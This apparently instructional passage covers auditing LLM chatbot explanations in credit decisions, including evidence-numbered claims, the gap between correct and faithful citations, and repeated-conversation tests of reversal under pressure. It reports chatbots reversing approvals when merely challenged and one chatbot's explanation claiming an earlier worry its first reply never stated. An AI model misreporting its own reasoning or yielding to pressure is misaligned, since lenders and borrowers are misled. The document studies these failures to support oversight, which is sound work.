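### Tying each claim to numbered evidence

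Checking is quicker if the chatbot gives an evidence number for each claim. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested such a system in *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions*. A conventional machine-learning model forecast share returns, and the researchers used SHAP to measure how much it relied on each of 30 share characteristics over six months. A language model then described how that reliance had changed. It also listed its claims in a fixed format with evidence numbers, and software compared each claim with the stored evidence.

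The results for the main language model, Qwen3-32B, depended heavily on how much calculation the researchers did for it beforehand.

| Evidence supplied | Claims that matched the evidence | Accuracy on changes over time | Accuracy on comparisons between characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw monthly figures | 69.6% | 34% | 53% |
| Also the calculated changes and trends | 90.3% | 99% | 57% |
| Also a list of which characteristics had overtaken others | 99.6% | 93% | 100% |

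The improvement came from giving the model finished calculations to report, so there is good reason to work out debt ratios and trends before asking a chatbot to write about them. Numbering alone can't explain the improvement, because the model had to cite evidence numbers in all three conditions.

Kim and colleagues' main score covers the listed claims, not the prose. In a separate check of 400 narratives, Claude Opus 5 judged that 399 conveyed the direction of change correctly, but rated them only about 2 out of 5 for drawing the evidence together. The narratives also describe the forecasting model, not the language model's own reasoning. They can be accurate even when the forecast is poor, and the correlation between the forecast and actual rankings of shares averaged only 0.036.

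A model given the right evidence can still report it incorrectly. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, gave a small language model the four factors that had most influenced a credit-scoring model, and whether each had raised or lowered the risk. In one case they audited, its explanation listed three factors as raising the risk when they had lowered it. A simple check would confirm that every factor in the explanation is on the list and has the right direction. The language model had only 2.7 billion parameters, so the mistake may be rarer in current chatbots, but the check takes little effort.

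### When a checkable justification is enough

An evidence number can show that a document supports a claim without showing that the model used the document. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction for citations and report that up to 57% of those they tested were not faithful. In an example from Khan and Bhuyan, a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After they added four words of its answer to an unrelated passage about a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that passage.

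A checkable justification is enough when people make the decision themselves from evidence they have confirmed. Suppose the officer verifies that the customer is leaving, calculates a 17% risk and refuses because the lender's limit is 10%. Her reasons are complete without explaining how the chatbot reached its answer, because that answer was only a suggestion. Similarly, if a written rule decides the case, the explanation has to match the rule. Arunkumar V points out that it then doesn't matter how the model produced the explanation.

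But the officer must actually decide on those grounds. If she accepts the chatbot's refusal first and then looks for documents to support it, the reasons she records are her own post-hoc rationalisation.

The lender needs evidence about the model's process if the chatbot's judgement decides the case, or if a refusal letter must by law give the factors actually used. It also needs this evidence to find out whether race affected an answer, or whether the chatbot will detect that a business depends on one customer in the next file. Rerunning the case and editing its inputs can show which inputs usually change the answer, but they don't give a complete account of how the model reached it. Asking the chatbot for that account only adds another explanation to test.

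### The record

The credit file should keep the chatbot's explanation separate from the lender's reasons. For the loan case, the record might look like this.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| First judgement | 5% risk, approve; full reply and list of documents attached |
| New fact | Customer providing 40% of revenue is leaving; confirmed with the company |
| Opinion expressed | Officer thought 5% far too low |
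| Full evidence in fresh conversations | 35 of 40 recommended refusal |
| Controls | Neutral request reversed 2 of 40, bare challenge 16 of 40, news 32 of 40 |
| Recalculated risk | 17%, assuming the news is four times as common among defaulters |
| Chatbot's explanation | Lost revenue; also claimed an early worry that its first reply did not mention |
| Decision | Officer refused because the recalculated risk exceeds the 10% limit |

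The team also has to save enough technical detail for somebody else to repeat the tests. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool for analysing safety hazards that records the model and its settings, the time of every request and a digital fingerprint of each prompt and reply. A fingerprint can reveal whether somebody has altered a text but not what it said, so a lender should keep the full text as well. Even then, a provider may return different output when the team repeats a request.

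### Cost, new versions and rare cases

The three controls require 120 conversations, the fresh evaluation requires 40, and two edited versions of the file require 80. Software can run these 240 conversations and count the recommendations, but someone has to read the explanations and check the sources. Halving the width of the 35-point interval would take about 160 conversations per condition instead of 40.

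For every loan, the officer can save the first judgement, separate facts from opinions, recalculate the main figures and record her reasons. Running the full set of conversations for every small loan would make little sense, so the team can do this for a sample of files and whenever a decision is unusually large or disputed. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026) likewise leaves the extent of design work, certification, training and human review to professional judgement.

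A new version of the model may respond to pressure differently, so the team should keep a fixed set of test files and rerun them after each change. It also has to allow for chance when comparing versions. If the challenge reverses 16 of 40 approvals with the old version and 12 of 40 with the new one, the difference is 10 points, with an interval from about −11 to 31, so there may have been no improvement. If the new version reverses only 6 of 40, the interval is about 6 to 44 and the improvement is probably real. The team should test important decisions before any dispute arises, because it can't test them further once the provider withdraws the version that made them.

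Forty conversations about one company show how much the chatbot varies on that file, but not how often it is right about similar companies. A fault that never appears in those 40 could also still occur in about 7% of such conversations. For an unusual borrower, the lender may have no past defaults to help estimate how much the news should raise the risk. But the officer may not need the exact figure, because any likelihood ratio above about 2.1 justifies a refusal.

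Sometimes the team can't repeat the judgement, perhaps because the chatbot used live market data that nobody saved. The officer can still check the stated facts and make her own decision from them. She should record that the cause of the chatbot's answer is unknown.
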